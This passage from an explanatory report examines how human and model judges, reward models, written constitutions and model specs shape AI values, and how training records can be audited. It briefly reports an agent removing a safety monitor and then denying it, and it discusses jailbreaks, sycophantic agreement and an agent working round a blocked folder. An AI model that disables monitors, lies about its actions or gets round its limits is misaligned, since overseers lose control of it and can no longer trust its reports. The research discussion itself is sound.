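| Where they lived | 53% Southeast Asia, 17% US | US | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Age | 75% under 35 | About 80% aged 45 or younger | Not given here |
| Education | 90% with a degree | Over 70% with a degree | Pay varied with education |
| How they should judge | By detailed written guidelines | By their own reading of "helpful" and "harmless" | By their own opinion |

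InstructGPT had about 40 judges and Community Alignment 3,603. Of those who worked on HH-RLHF, 68% were White.

Where judges live matters less if the developers train them to agree with someone else. OpenAI selected its contractors partly by how closely their rankings and their sense of what was sensitive matched the researchers', so a judge in Manila was supposed to choose roughly as a researcher in San Francisco would. Anthropic deliberately didn't screen for agreement and hoped for diverse views. Both policies are defensible. OpenAI's produces more consistent data and concentrates influence in the people who wrote the guidelines, while Anthropic's gives more influence to whoever signs up for online work.

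The instructions also specify which good quality takes priority when two conflict. OpenAI told InstructGPT's judges to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when evaluating the finished model. OpenAI later took the full instructions offline, and Lambert recovered a copy.

When nobody gives such instructions, judges follow their own purposes. The Arena dataset comes from a public website where visitors type a request, see answers from two chatbots and vote. These are some of the preferences that Movva and colleagues found, as changes in an answer's chance of winning:

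| Dataset | What the answer did | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refused the request | −31 |
| Arena | Used headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engaged with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| PRISM | Declined to give an opinion on a controversial subject | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserted a definite opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasised sustainability | −34 |
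| Reddit | Used informal language or slang | +7 |

Arena's visitors penalized refusals more than anything else and often chose an answer with unsafe content over a correct refusal, whereas HH-RLHF's judges preferred the refusal. Much of this difference arises because Arena's visitors want their requests fulfilled, while Anthropic paid its judges to look for harm. Developers commonly mix the two datasets, which trains one reward model on conflicting judgments about when to refuse.

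Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena's votes and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. It scored 8.9%. They tried to correct this by reversing the 1,000 votes in which the refusal feature was strongest. The score rose to 46.2%, with little or no loss in the model's other abilities. Few developers would object to that result, but it required overruling those votes. Arena's visitors also disliked answers that avoided sexual roleplay, by 14 points, and it is less obvious that an adult's vote on those answers needs correcting.

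The figure for sustainability suggests that these numbers don't always reflect judges' opinions of a subject. Three quarters of Community Alignment's judges placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the figure. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to give lower scores to any answer that mentions sustainability, even when the user asked about it.

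Some choices may not reflect any opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of research in which people answered survey questions on matters they had never thought about. In two preference datasets, they removed the judges who contradicted themselves most. This reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent judges' errors leaned in one direction, so a developer can't count on them to cancel out. If these judges had been guessing at random, removing them would mostly have made the verdicts clearer.

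*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes another way errors could become correlated. Judges usually work for pay inside managed projects, and conditions they share could bias many of their choices in the same direction. A thousand labels would then provide less evidence than a thousand independent labels. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to test, and it is plausible enough that developers should record when and how people worked.

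### Models in place of human judges

Because human judges are slow and expensive, developers increasingly have a language model make the comparisons, often following written principles. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) summarises the evidence. For summaries and for helpful and harmless dialogue, training on a model's preferences works about as well as training on people's. GPT-4's choices agree with human choices about as often as two people agree with each other. But model judges tend to favour longer answers, their own answers, and answers shown in a particular position. Model judges of harm can do little better than chance when attackers probe a system in unfamiliar ways.

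The rate of agreement is weak reassurance because two judges can each agree with the public 80% of the time, one making scattered mistakes and the other consistently preferring long answers. Training a reward model averages out the scattered mistakes, but the model learns the preference for length. If one model labels all 125,000 pairs, any bias it has will affect the whole dataset, whereas forty people at least have somewhat different biases.

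Recent studies have found such leanings in narrower settings. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared how people and models judge long answers with references, and found substantial differences. On some data, superficial features such as the year of a cited work influenced the models' judgments, and the models penalised inconsistent citations differently from people. The paper suggests letting model judges open the cited documents.

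*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared the qualities that models associate with engaging answers to the engagement that answers received on online platforms. The models' preferences were internally consistent but did not necessarily match what users responded to, and may have overweighted explicitly logical presentation. Arena's votes on refusals suggest that engagement is a questionable standard for a chatbot, but the study still gives reason to doubt that a model judge can stand in for the public.

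People still influence the process, but less directly than before. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano's generative reward model on human preferences from HelpSteer3, a selection of Arena votes and synthetic safety data. But Chalkidis reports that models now generate most of the data Meta and Alibaba use at this stage, so a few human comparisons may influence the finished chatbot through several models, each with its own biases.

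### Combining judges who disagree

Developers usually discard most of the information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another before training on their comparisons. For InstructGPT, judges ranked four to nine answers at a time, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs and dropped the ties. Anthropic's judges could say how strongly they preferred an answer, but Anthropic left out the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Meta kept more of this information for Llama 2 by training its reward model to put a wider gap between two answers' scores when the judge's preference was stronger.

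The comparisons then go into one pool, without the judges' names. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) points out that reward models and DPO often assume that all judges want the same thing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes what happens when they don't. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the training data, such as the judge's income, mood or instructions.

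Suppose that judges compare every pair of answers equally often, and let p(a, b) be the share who choose a over b. Training settles where no small change in any reward would lower the loss. For each answer a, this means that its predicted wins match its observed wins:

Σ_b σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b p(a, b)

Both sums run over all the other answers b. The left side increases with r_a, so the answer with the largest right side gets the highest reward. Up to a constant factor, the right side is the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average success against all the others. Standard training therefore ranks the answers by this rule, whether or not the developers know it.

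For example, someone might ask whether to confront a colleague and get three answers. A is blunt, B is tactful and C is evasive. Of the judges, 60% rank them A > B > C and 40% rank them B > C > A.

| Answer | Share choosing it over A | Over B | Over C | Borda score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B (tactful) | 0.4 | | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| C (evasive) | 0.4 | 0 | | 0.4 | −1.24 |

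A wins a majority against each rival, but B has the higher Borda score and gets the top reward. The rewards in the last column solve the equation above, with A's set to zero. The reward model predicts that 58% of judges will choose B over A, but 60% choose A. More data would not correct this, because one number per answer cannot reproduce all three results.

B may well be the better outcome, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of the judges rank A, the blunt answer, last. Someone who believes in majority rule would still choose A, and no experiment can show whether majority rule or compromise is right. The voting rule is therefore a value choice, which developers make by default when they use the standard loss.

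The result also depends on which answers the developers generated. If they had left out C, A would have been compared only with B, won with 60%, and received the higher reward. Including C reverses the order of A and B, even though C is nobody's favourite.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda voting also rewards dishonesty. If the 60% who like the blunt answer (A) pretended to prefer the evasive one (C) to the tactful one (B), A would win with a score of 1.2, against 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B. Paid judges have little reason to misreport their preferences, but an organised group voting on a public website might have one.

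A more practical worry is that counting choices ignores how much is at stake for each person. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a chatbot advises pupils on applying to college, and most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US subsidy for poorer students. Suppose 80% of users are well off, and mentioning the grant gives each of them one unit of annoyance and each of the others 20 units of benefit. The average effect is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = +3.2, yet users prefer the answer without the grant in four out of five comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

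A better algorithm can't always fix this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons, however many, don't in general contain enough information to recover the average benefit. They add that weighting people by how strongly they feel is also dangerous, since it would give the most power to those with the most extreme preferences.

HH-RLHF is a real example. Anthropic asked for the more helpful answer in one half of the data and the more harmless one in the other, but the pooled comparisons don't record which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness half gave the harmful answer the higher reward 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on the harmlessness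 half. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers to ordinary questions. The combined model identified those well but still gave the harmful answer the higher reward in 25% of the jailbreaks.

As a remedy, they had the reward model predict a range of rewards for each answer, with a wider range where judges seem to disagree. Scoring answers by the bottom of the range cut the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The method needs no record of who gave which judgement, but it gives whichever group dislikes an answer most something close to a veto. That helps against jailbreaks, but in the college example it could also stop the chatbot from discussing any subject that badly irritates a few people.

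### The model a reward model starts from

Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further on comparisons, so it begins with whatever that model learned in pretraining. Christian and colleagues tested whether this starting point affects what the reward model favors. They built on exhaustive token search, a method in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a short question. When the question was to name the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". One based on Meta's Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

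To see whether the pattern was general, the researchers gave ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They then examined how the models ranked words from lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. Some of these words concern agency, the pursuit of one's own goals ("success", "skills"), and others concern communion, or relations with other people ("friends", "love").

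For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The difference was medium-sized. Both groups had more communion than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, with averages of five and zero for the Gemma-based models and 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based ones.

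The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words before reward-model training. Christian and colleagues compared 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models. In every one, Llama gave a relatively higher probability to "Freedom" and Gemma to "Love", and the gap mostly widened with model size.

More comparisons narrowed this gap but did not reliably close it. The researchers trained small reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed the same. They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, and it took about 100,000 to bring the two models close together. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from the other two at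 106,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between two reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group had used a technique that preserves the original model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its leanings.

Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, so the largest companies may have enough data to overcome such a difference. Developers with fewer resources often don't, and they are also the most likely to build on somebody else's model.

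The main weakness of the evidence is that it rests on single-word answers. Few people ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever, and a high score for "Freedom" doesn't show that a reward model would give a higher score to advice to put a career before a family. Earlier searches for high-scoring answers of several tokens gave similar results, which slightly strengthens the evidence, but those answers are still far shorter than an ordinary reply. The study also focused on two dimensions of value, and base models may differ more or less on others.

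In the formula for post-training, the starting model may supply both π_old, the behaviour that training must not stray too far from, and the rewards that are supposed to correct that behaviour. A developer who builds both from Gemma would be using Gemma's leanings to check behaviour that also comes from Gemma.

Now that the difference is known, choosing between Llama and Gemma is partly a value choice when the two perform about equally well. Developers can't yet tell how much of the difference users would notice.

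## Written principles used in training

A judge's comparison records which answer won but not why. Developers can also write down what they want from a model in plain language and use those principles to produce or judge training examples. Anyone can read and dispute the principles, as with the prompt behind FineWeb-Edu, but another model usually has to interpret them in each case.

### From a sentence to a reward

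Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method. The researchers started with a model that had learned to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. They wrote a list of short principles, which they called a constitution, and in the first stage used them to correct the model's answers:

1. Send the model a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.
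2. Draw a principle at random and ask the model to criticise its own answer by that principle.
3. Ask it to rewrite the answer in the light of the criticism, then repeat with newly drawn principles.
4. Train a model on the prompts and the rewritten answers, leaving out the principles and the criticism.

In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge model chose between them by one randomly drawn principle. One principle asked for the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The judge model's choice comes with a probability q that A is better, so the loss for training the reward model becomes

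−q·log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q)·log σ(r_B − r_A)

This is smallest when r_A − r_B = log(q/(1 − q)). The target gap between the rewards is therefore 1.39 when the judge is 80% sure of A, and 4.6 when it is 99% sure. When Bai and colleagues let the judge reason step by step first, q was nearly always close to 0 or 1, and training on the judge's choices produced extreme answers. They then limited q to between 0.4 and 0.6, which caps the target gap at 0.41.

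People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than a similarly helpful model trained entirely on human comparisons.

Because the judge applied one random principle at a time, a subject's share of the comparisons depended on how many principles covered it. Four differently worded principles against insults would govern four times as many comparisons as a single principle about privacy. The researchers admitted that they had chosen the list in a fairly ad hoc way, but it was easy to correct. When models began to lecture users, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy answers. Correcting human preference data would have meant collecting new comparisons or relabelling existing ones.

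### Training a model on the text itself

The 2022 method trains a model to write answers that a judge would pick using the principles, but the model doesn't have to learn the principles themselves. Developers have since begun to train models on the text of the principles as well. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024) gives a reasoning model a prompt with the relevant part of a written policy and has it reason about the policy before it answers. A judge model that can also read the policy picks the best results. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and trains on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers, so that the model learns to recall the policy without being shown it. In a further round of training, the judge's scores serve as rewards.

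According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses its current constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank answers. The synthetic data include documents that help the model learn and understand the constitution, and conversations where the constitution might apply. This resembles the training on stories about AI described earlier, except that these documents explain the reasons for a principle as well as illustrating it.

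In late 2025, before Anthropic published the document, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values that was not in its instructions. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the company had used the document in training. The published version is more than 35,000 tokens long. Weiss's discovery rules out that the document was written only for publicity, but a model that can recite a text doesn't necessarily act on it.

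### What three companies wrote

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) replaced Anthropic's earlier list of standalone principles with a long explanation of why Claude should act in certain ways. Its listed authors include several Claude models, so earlier models helped write the text used to train later ones. Anthropic applies the constitution to its general-access models, and some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

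The constitution ranks safety, which it defines as not undermining appropriate human oversight, above ethics. Its stated reason is that training may have given the model mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone noticing. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not resist by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging their work. Someone who trusted the model's ethics more than the company's could reasonably want the opposite order. A few hard constraints, including a ban on helping with biological weapons, apply regardless of any arguments against them.

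The constitution leaves most decisions about risky requests to Claude's judgement. It suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a particular message in a given setting. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would use the answer to do harm, and grant others even if most senders meant harm, because the answer could do little damage. These proportions are thresholds like the harm filter's. Refusing at one in a thousand means treating one harmful use as at least 999 times as bad as one wrongful refusal, by the formula c_good/(c_good + c_bad). For requests between the two extremes, the constitution describes considerations such as the severity and reversibility of the harm, but it gives no number for a locksmith's question or a query about drug doses.

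OpenAI's Model Spec reads more like a rulebook, though the October 2026 version explains its rules somewhat more. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a Spec organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

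Each rule has a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the hard rules, but users can change defaults. The model may infer from context that someone wants a different tone, but it may argue for one side of a disputed question only when explicitly asked. The rules therefore state openly when the model may take a side, which preference data can leave unclear. People reward what pleases them, as Arena's votes showed, so a model trained on such votes could learn to guess a user's politics and agree.

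OpenAI's Model Spec leaves the model to judge when to question a person's wishes. In passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against both a model that only follows instructions literally and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user dictates an email that the model judges angry enough to mention, the model can point out that they might regret sending it, but it must not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision.

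OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether a model should have moral aims of its own. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which predates the reorganisation, describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously. OpenAI worries that training models to pick which instructions to obey by their effect on society would make the company the judge of morality for everyone. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values and to rely on them in situations the company's guidance doesn't cover. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the new Spec has widened the difference. Both approaches still require the developer to make moral judgments. A model that defers to its users gives more help to people with harmful plans and less protection to those the plans would hurt, while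 a model with a conscience acts on values its developer chose.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code for the models it develops itself (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft had not used it in training, so nobody can yet measure its effects. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. This openly disfavours users who mainly want the work done, but the model still has to recognise a workaround. For example, an agent that can't open a folder might find the same file in a backup it has permission to read, and the rule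 doesn't settle whether opening the backup is a workaround.

### Letting the public write the principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked a roughly representative sample of about a thousand American adults to help write a constitution. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and voted on each other's through Polis, an online tool for finding agreement. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers used the results.

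Polis sorts people into groups that tend to vote alike. To choose statements, the researchers used a measure that, leaving aside a small correction for group size, multiplies the shares of each group who agree:

consensus = (share agreeing in group 1) × (share agreeing in group 2)

Suppose one group has 80% of the participants and the other has 20%. If 95% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller group support a statement, it has 80% support overall but a consensus score of only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A statement with 65% support in both groups has less support overall but a consensus score of 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42, so it ranks higher. Ordinary preference training counts each comparison equally, so the larger group would prevail. The measure protects minorities if Polis detects them as a group.

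Selecting principles by consensus also leaves out the questions on which people most need a decision. Statements that the AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first, or put individual liberty above collective welfare, were left out because the groups disagreed about them. A model trained on the remaining principles still has to answer users who ask about such conflicts, and its answers will depend on what it learned elsewhere.

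About half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic was already using. The rest put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. Two otherwise similar models, one trained on each constitution, did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people rated them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social categories of a standard test. Anthropic also added respect for disability rights to the constitution of Claude 3, a commercial product, and credited this project for the principle.

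*Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a survey of more than a thousand people in several countries, who ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared these with the rankings its Model Spec implied and used the disagreements to find passages to revise. The participants mostly agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes. Participants also favored political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of targeting people on a large scale, and erotica for adults, which it postponed.

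Anthropic's American participants could propose principles that the company had not thought of, while OpenAI's participants could only react to the cases they were shown. In both projects the company kept the final say. People from OpenAI's research, product, legal and other departments approve changes to the Model Spec, though the company did ask members of the public where they disagree with the October version, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

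### Do models follow the text?

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Spec, and its March 2026 article gives several reasons. Training lags behind revisions, can accidentally teach contrary behaviour, and can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. The lag is partly deliberate, since OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour it expects within three months. But the lag can't explain every departure from the Spec. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed a week before the October revision that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

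*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for failures systematically. The researchers had language models write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. For instance, a manager might ask how to price a medicine in rich and poor regions, which sets profit against fairness. The researchers then measured how strongly the answers of twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI favoured each value. The models diverged significantly on more than 70,000 of the requests. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's and xAI's models efficiency.

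Models from different companies could disagree only because their companies wrote different principles, so the researchers also checked OpenAI's models against OpenAI's own Spec. They found 5 to 13 times as many violations on requests where the twelve models disagreed strongly as on requests where the models agreed. They attribute many of these violations to the wording of the Spec. Some principles contradict each other, such as assuming the best about a user and avoiding enabling harm. Others are too vague for models to apply consistently, or too coarse to distinguish a curt refusal from one that suggests a safer alternative.

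The ratio makes disagreement an easy way to find weak passages, because nobody has to decide the right answer in advance. It is a poor measure of how often models break the rules in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases. A request for a recipe, for example, rarely puts two of a chatbot's principles in conflict.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) extracted more than 100 statements from developers' published guidelines and wrote prompts to test each one. It tested 16 models from six developers, using the developers' own models among the judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20% between providers. At a minimum, a company's model should satisfy the company's guidelines when another of its models is the judge, but some did not do so consistently.

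OpenAI has since published its own tests, the Model Spec Evals, released in March 2026. They cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible, with a few examples each. Newer models comply better than older ones, though OpenAI says a small part of the improvement arises because it held older models to rules written after their release. The tests help identify which sections models follow worst. But with only a few examples per assertion, they can miss the unusual situations that OpenAI gives as a reason for failures. The company that wrote the rules and trained the models also chose the examples.

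### The same words in different models

The best argument for written principles is that outsiders can catch a change in them. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions of the Spec line by line and found that OpenAI had moved the rule about controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. OpenAI had also deleted whole sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious", and described the deletion as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Whoever is right, a reader with both texts could find the decision and argue about it within days. If OpenAI had made the same change by replacing comparisons in its preference data, nobody outside the company would have known where to look.

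Written principles can also reveal a developer's motives. One of OpenAI's three stated goals for the Spec is to maintain its own licence to operate. Few of the quality filters or data mixtures described earlier came with a statement of this kind.

Publishing a principle fixes its wording but not how a model will apply it. The stress test offers fairly direct evidence of this. Three models from different companies judged whether the same answers complied with the same Spec, and they agreed only moderately. Since the text was constant, the difference came from the judging models. Christian and colleagues' work on "Love" and "Freedom" suggests one possible source. A judge built on Llama and one built on Gemma could apply "human agency" and "care" with different emphasis, though that study did not test written principles.

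Perfect agreement would be an unfair standard, since human judges also disagree about hard cases and the stress test had no human panel for comparison. But courts publish opinions explaining their disagreements, and their rulings can be appealed. During training, a judge model can decide hundreds of thousands of comparisons before anyone reads one.

Examples can narrow the range of interpretations if different interpretations would lead to different responses. Two readings of "act with care" will both forbid mocking someone who is bereaved, so an example about mockery doesn't show which reading is meant. A case in which a patient asks about treatment but not about how long they have to live would distinguish them. OpenAI says it prefers borderline examples like this. In one from before the October revision, the model helps with a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding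 an ethical justification, which clearly takes a position on a disputed question. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new examples is that too many have obvious answers.

How much readers can learn about a value choice from a written principle therefore depends on how specific the wording is. "Argue for one side only when explicitly asked" can be checked with a few dozen pairs of prompts, and a critic who dislikes it knows what to oppose. "Act with care" leaves most of the decision to the model's learned representation of care. Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved towards explanations and broad values, because no list of rules anticipates every case and a model that understands a reason may extend it sensibly. However, this makes the outcome depend more on learned representations that nobody wrote. OpenAI gives a similar reason for keeping explicit rules, arguing that if the model were told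 only to be helpful and safe, it would decide where refusals should begin and people would have no way to debate that decision.

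## Auditing the record: what documents and disclosures show

Anyone can read the principles that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, but decisions about sources, filters, proportions and judges are mostly recorded in private files. To examine those decisions, an outsider needs either the files or a good description of them. An audit, whether by insiders or outsiders, examines which value choices a developer made and what effects they had. Some audits test the finished model, while others work from the record, meaning the data, code and documents that went into it.

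### Programs compared with people

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that discrimination should be easier to prove when a program makes the decision than when a person does, provided the law makes firms keep the right materials.

A recruiter who turns down women may lie about the reason or not know it. Statistics don't help much if the firm has hired 10 people in five years and 20 qualifications might have mattered. Someone who builds a hiring program has to choose the outcome it predicts, the past employees it learns from and the facts about applicants it may use. A police chief can simply ask for "good officers", but someone building a program to pick them has to choose something countable, such as arrests. That choice is then in a file, and a court can ask whether it was reasonable.

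Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, which gives each applicant a score, from the trainer, which produces the screener from past data. Once people have chosen the outcome, the possible predictors, and the training procedure with its data, the trainer produces the screener mechanically. Any gap between groups must come from one of those choices or from differences that exist outside the program. An auditor can change one choice, run the trainer again and see how much the gap changes. Obermeyer's team did something similar when it trained models that differed only in the outcome they predicted.

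Rerunning the trainer can also expose sabotage. A firm might deliberately build an inaccurate screener whose errors hurt one group. If an outside expert trains a much more accurate screener from the same outcome, predictors and data, the firm needs to explain the difference.

None of this requires understanding the screener's internal workings. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that reading a program's code can't in general reveal what it will do, so an auditor has to run it anyway. Their argument therefore applies to learned representations as well as to features specified by people, and losing the list of features hinders an auditor less than it might seem.

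It does require a lot of access, because the firm must store every component, including the training data, and let others examine and experiment with them. Without such safeguards, according to the paper, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. The argument also applies only to decisions that a firm makes repeatedly with a fixed system. Companies that run search engines and online advertising retrain their systems so often that they may have no snapshot to go back to.

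### From one target to trillions of tokens

A language model mostly meets the condition about staying fixed, because a developer can store the data and code of a pretraining run. In other respects, it is very different from a hiring program.

The outcome that a language model is trained to predict is explicit. In pretraining it is the next token, which nearly every developer uses, so an auditor learns little from it. The choices that distinguish one model from another are in the data. In post-training the outcome is usually a reward that represents somebody's judgement of an answer. Kleinberg and colleagues think that predicting human judgements, such as managers' ratings, instead of an external measure may be the most important way for bias to enter a program by accident. A reward model predicts judgements by design, and a poem or a piece of advice has no external measure, such as sales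 figures, to predict instead.

The data are also too large for a person to read. A hiring dataset with one row per past employee fits in a spreadsheet, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. One person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 57,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens, assuming three quarters of a word per token.

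Rerunning the trainer is harder still for a large model. An auditor can retrain a small hiring model dozens of ways on an ordinary computer. Tice and colleagues could afford to train each version of their model on stories about AI only once, and commercial models are far larger. Small models can sometimes stand in for big ones, as they did in the search for Olmo 3's data mixture. But when OpenAI tried the stories about AI on a much stronger model, most of the effect on conduct disappeared. An auditor therefore can't assume that retraining a small model will show what happened in a large one.

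The test for sabotage requires a single outcome, because otherwise it is unclear what "more accurate" means. A developer who shifts training from Swahili to English may well lower the average loss, and an outside expert who tried to beat that average would then find nothing wrong.

Finally, developers now use other models in training. If one model wrote part of the training text and another judged the answers, an auditor tracing the source of a tendency may also need those models' training records.

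The argument still holds in principle, because a developer who kept everything could answer questions about its decisions that no recruiter could answer about their own. Whether outsiders benefit depends on what they can see and what they can afford to rerun.

### Datasheets, indexes and open pipelines

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. *Datasheets for Datasets* lists questions for a dataset's creators about why they made it, who paid for it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and which uses others should avoid. An honest datasheet can save an auditor months of work, and it records the creators' motives, which the data don't reveal.

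But datasheets are voluntary, and the people being audited write them. Such documentation is also often missing. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, the equivalent document for a model. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) adds that people build datasets by trial and error and afterwards describe the process as a neat sequence of steps. Readers of that description can't see where somebody could have decided differently.

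A searchable index lets outsiders check the data themselves. Like the index of a book, it lists the documents that contain each word, so a program can count or retrieve passages without rereading the whole collection. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Yanai Elazar and colleagues built tools for counting and searching and applied them to ten large open collections. They found that about half the documents in one popular collection, RedPajama, were duplicates, and that some collections contained questions from benchmarks used to test models.

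People can use an index to find only what they think to search for, and only in the text that was kept after filtering. Dodge and colleagues could measure how C4's word-list filter affected different dialects because they had a version of the collection from before it was applied. A search of the finished C4 would have shown that pages in African American English are rare, but not that a filter had removed so many of them.

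The fullest records come from open pipelines, in which a developer publishes the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. The Allen Institute for AI does this for its Olmo models, so Blank and colleagues could investigate why the smaller Olmo 3 model gave in to false claims more often after direct preference optimisation. They found almost no examples of giving in to false claims in the preference data, although such examples would have been the natural explanation.

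The documentation also records which pairs were labelled without a judge. Blank's group trained again on those pairs alone, and then with their labels swapped. They traced the behaviour to the decision to count the larger model's answer as the better one, although the pairs themselves would have looked harmless to someone who only read them.

This is the kind of check Kleinberg and colleagues had in mind, and it was feasible because this stage of training is short. Outsiders can check much less about a closed model. They can sometimes estimate the languages in a tokenizer's training text from the order of its merges, but otherwise they depend on what the company tells them.

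### California's twelve questions

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to publicly post a "high-level summary" of a system's training datasets before releasing or substantially modifying it. The law covers both free and paid systems released since the start of 2022. It exempts systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal agencies.

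The law lists twelve items, set out in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*. Most cover facts, such as who owns the datasets, roughly how much data they hold, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected them and whether it used synthetic data. Two also cover purposes, requiring the developer to describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose and to say whether it cleaned or modified the data, and why.

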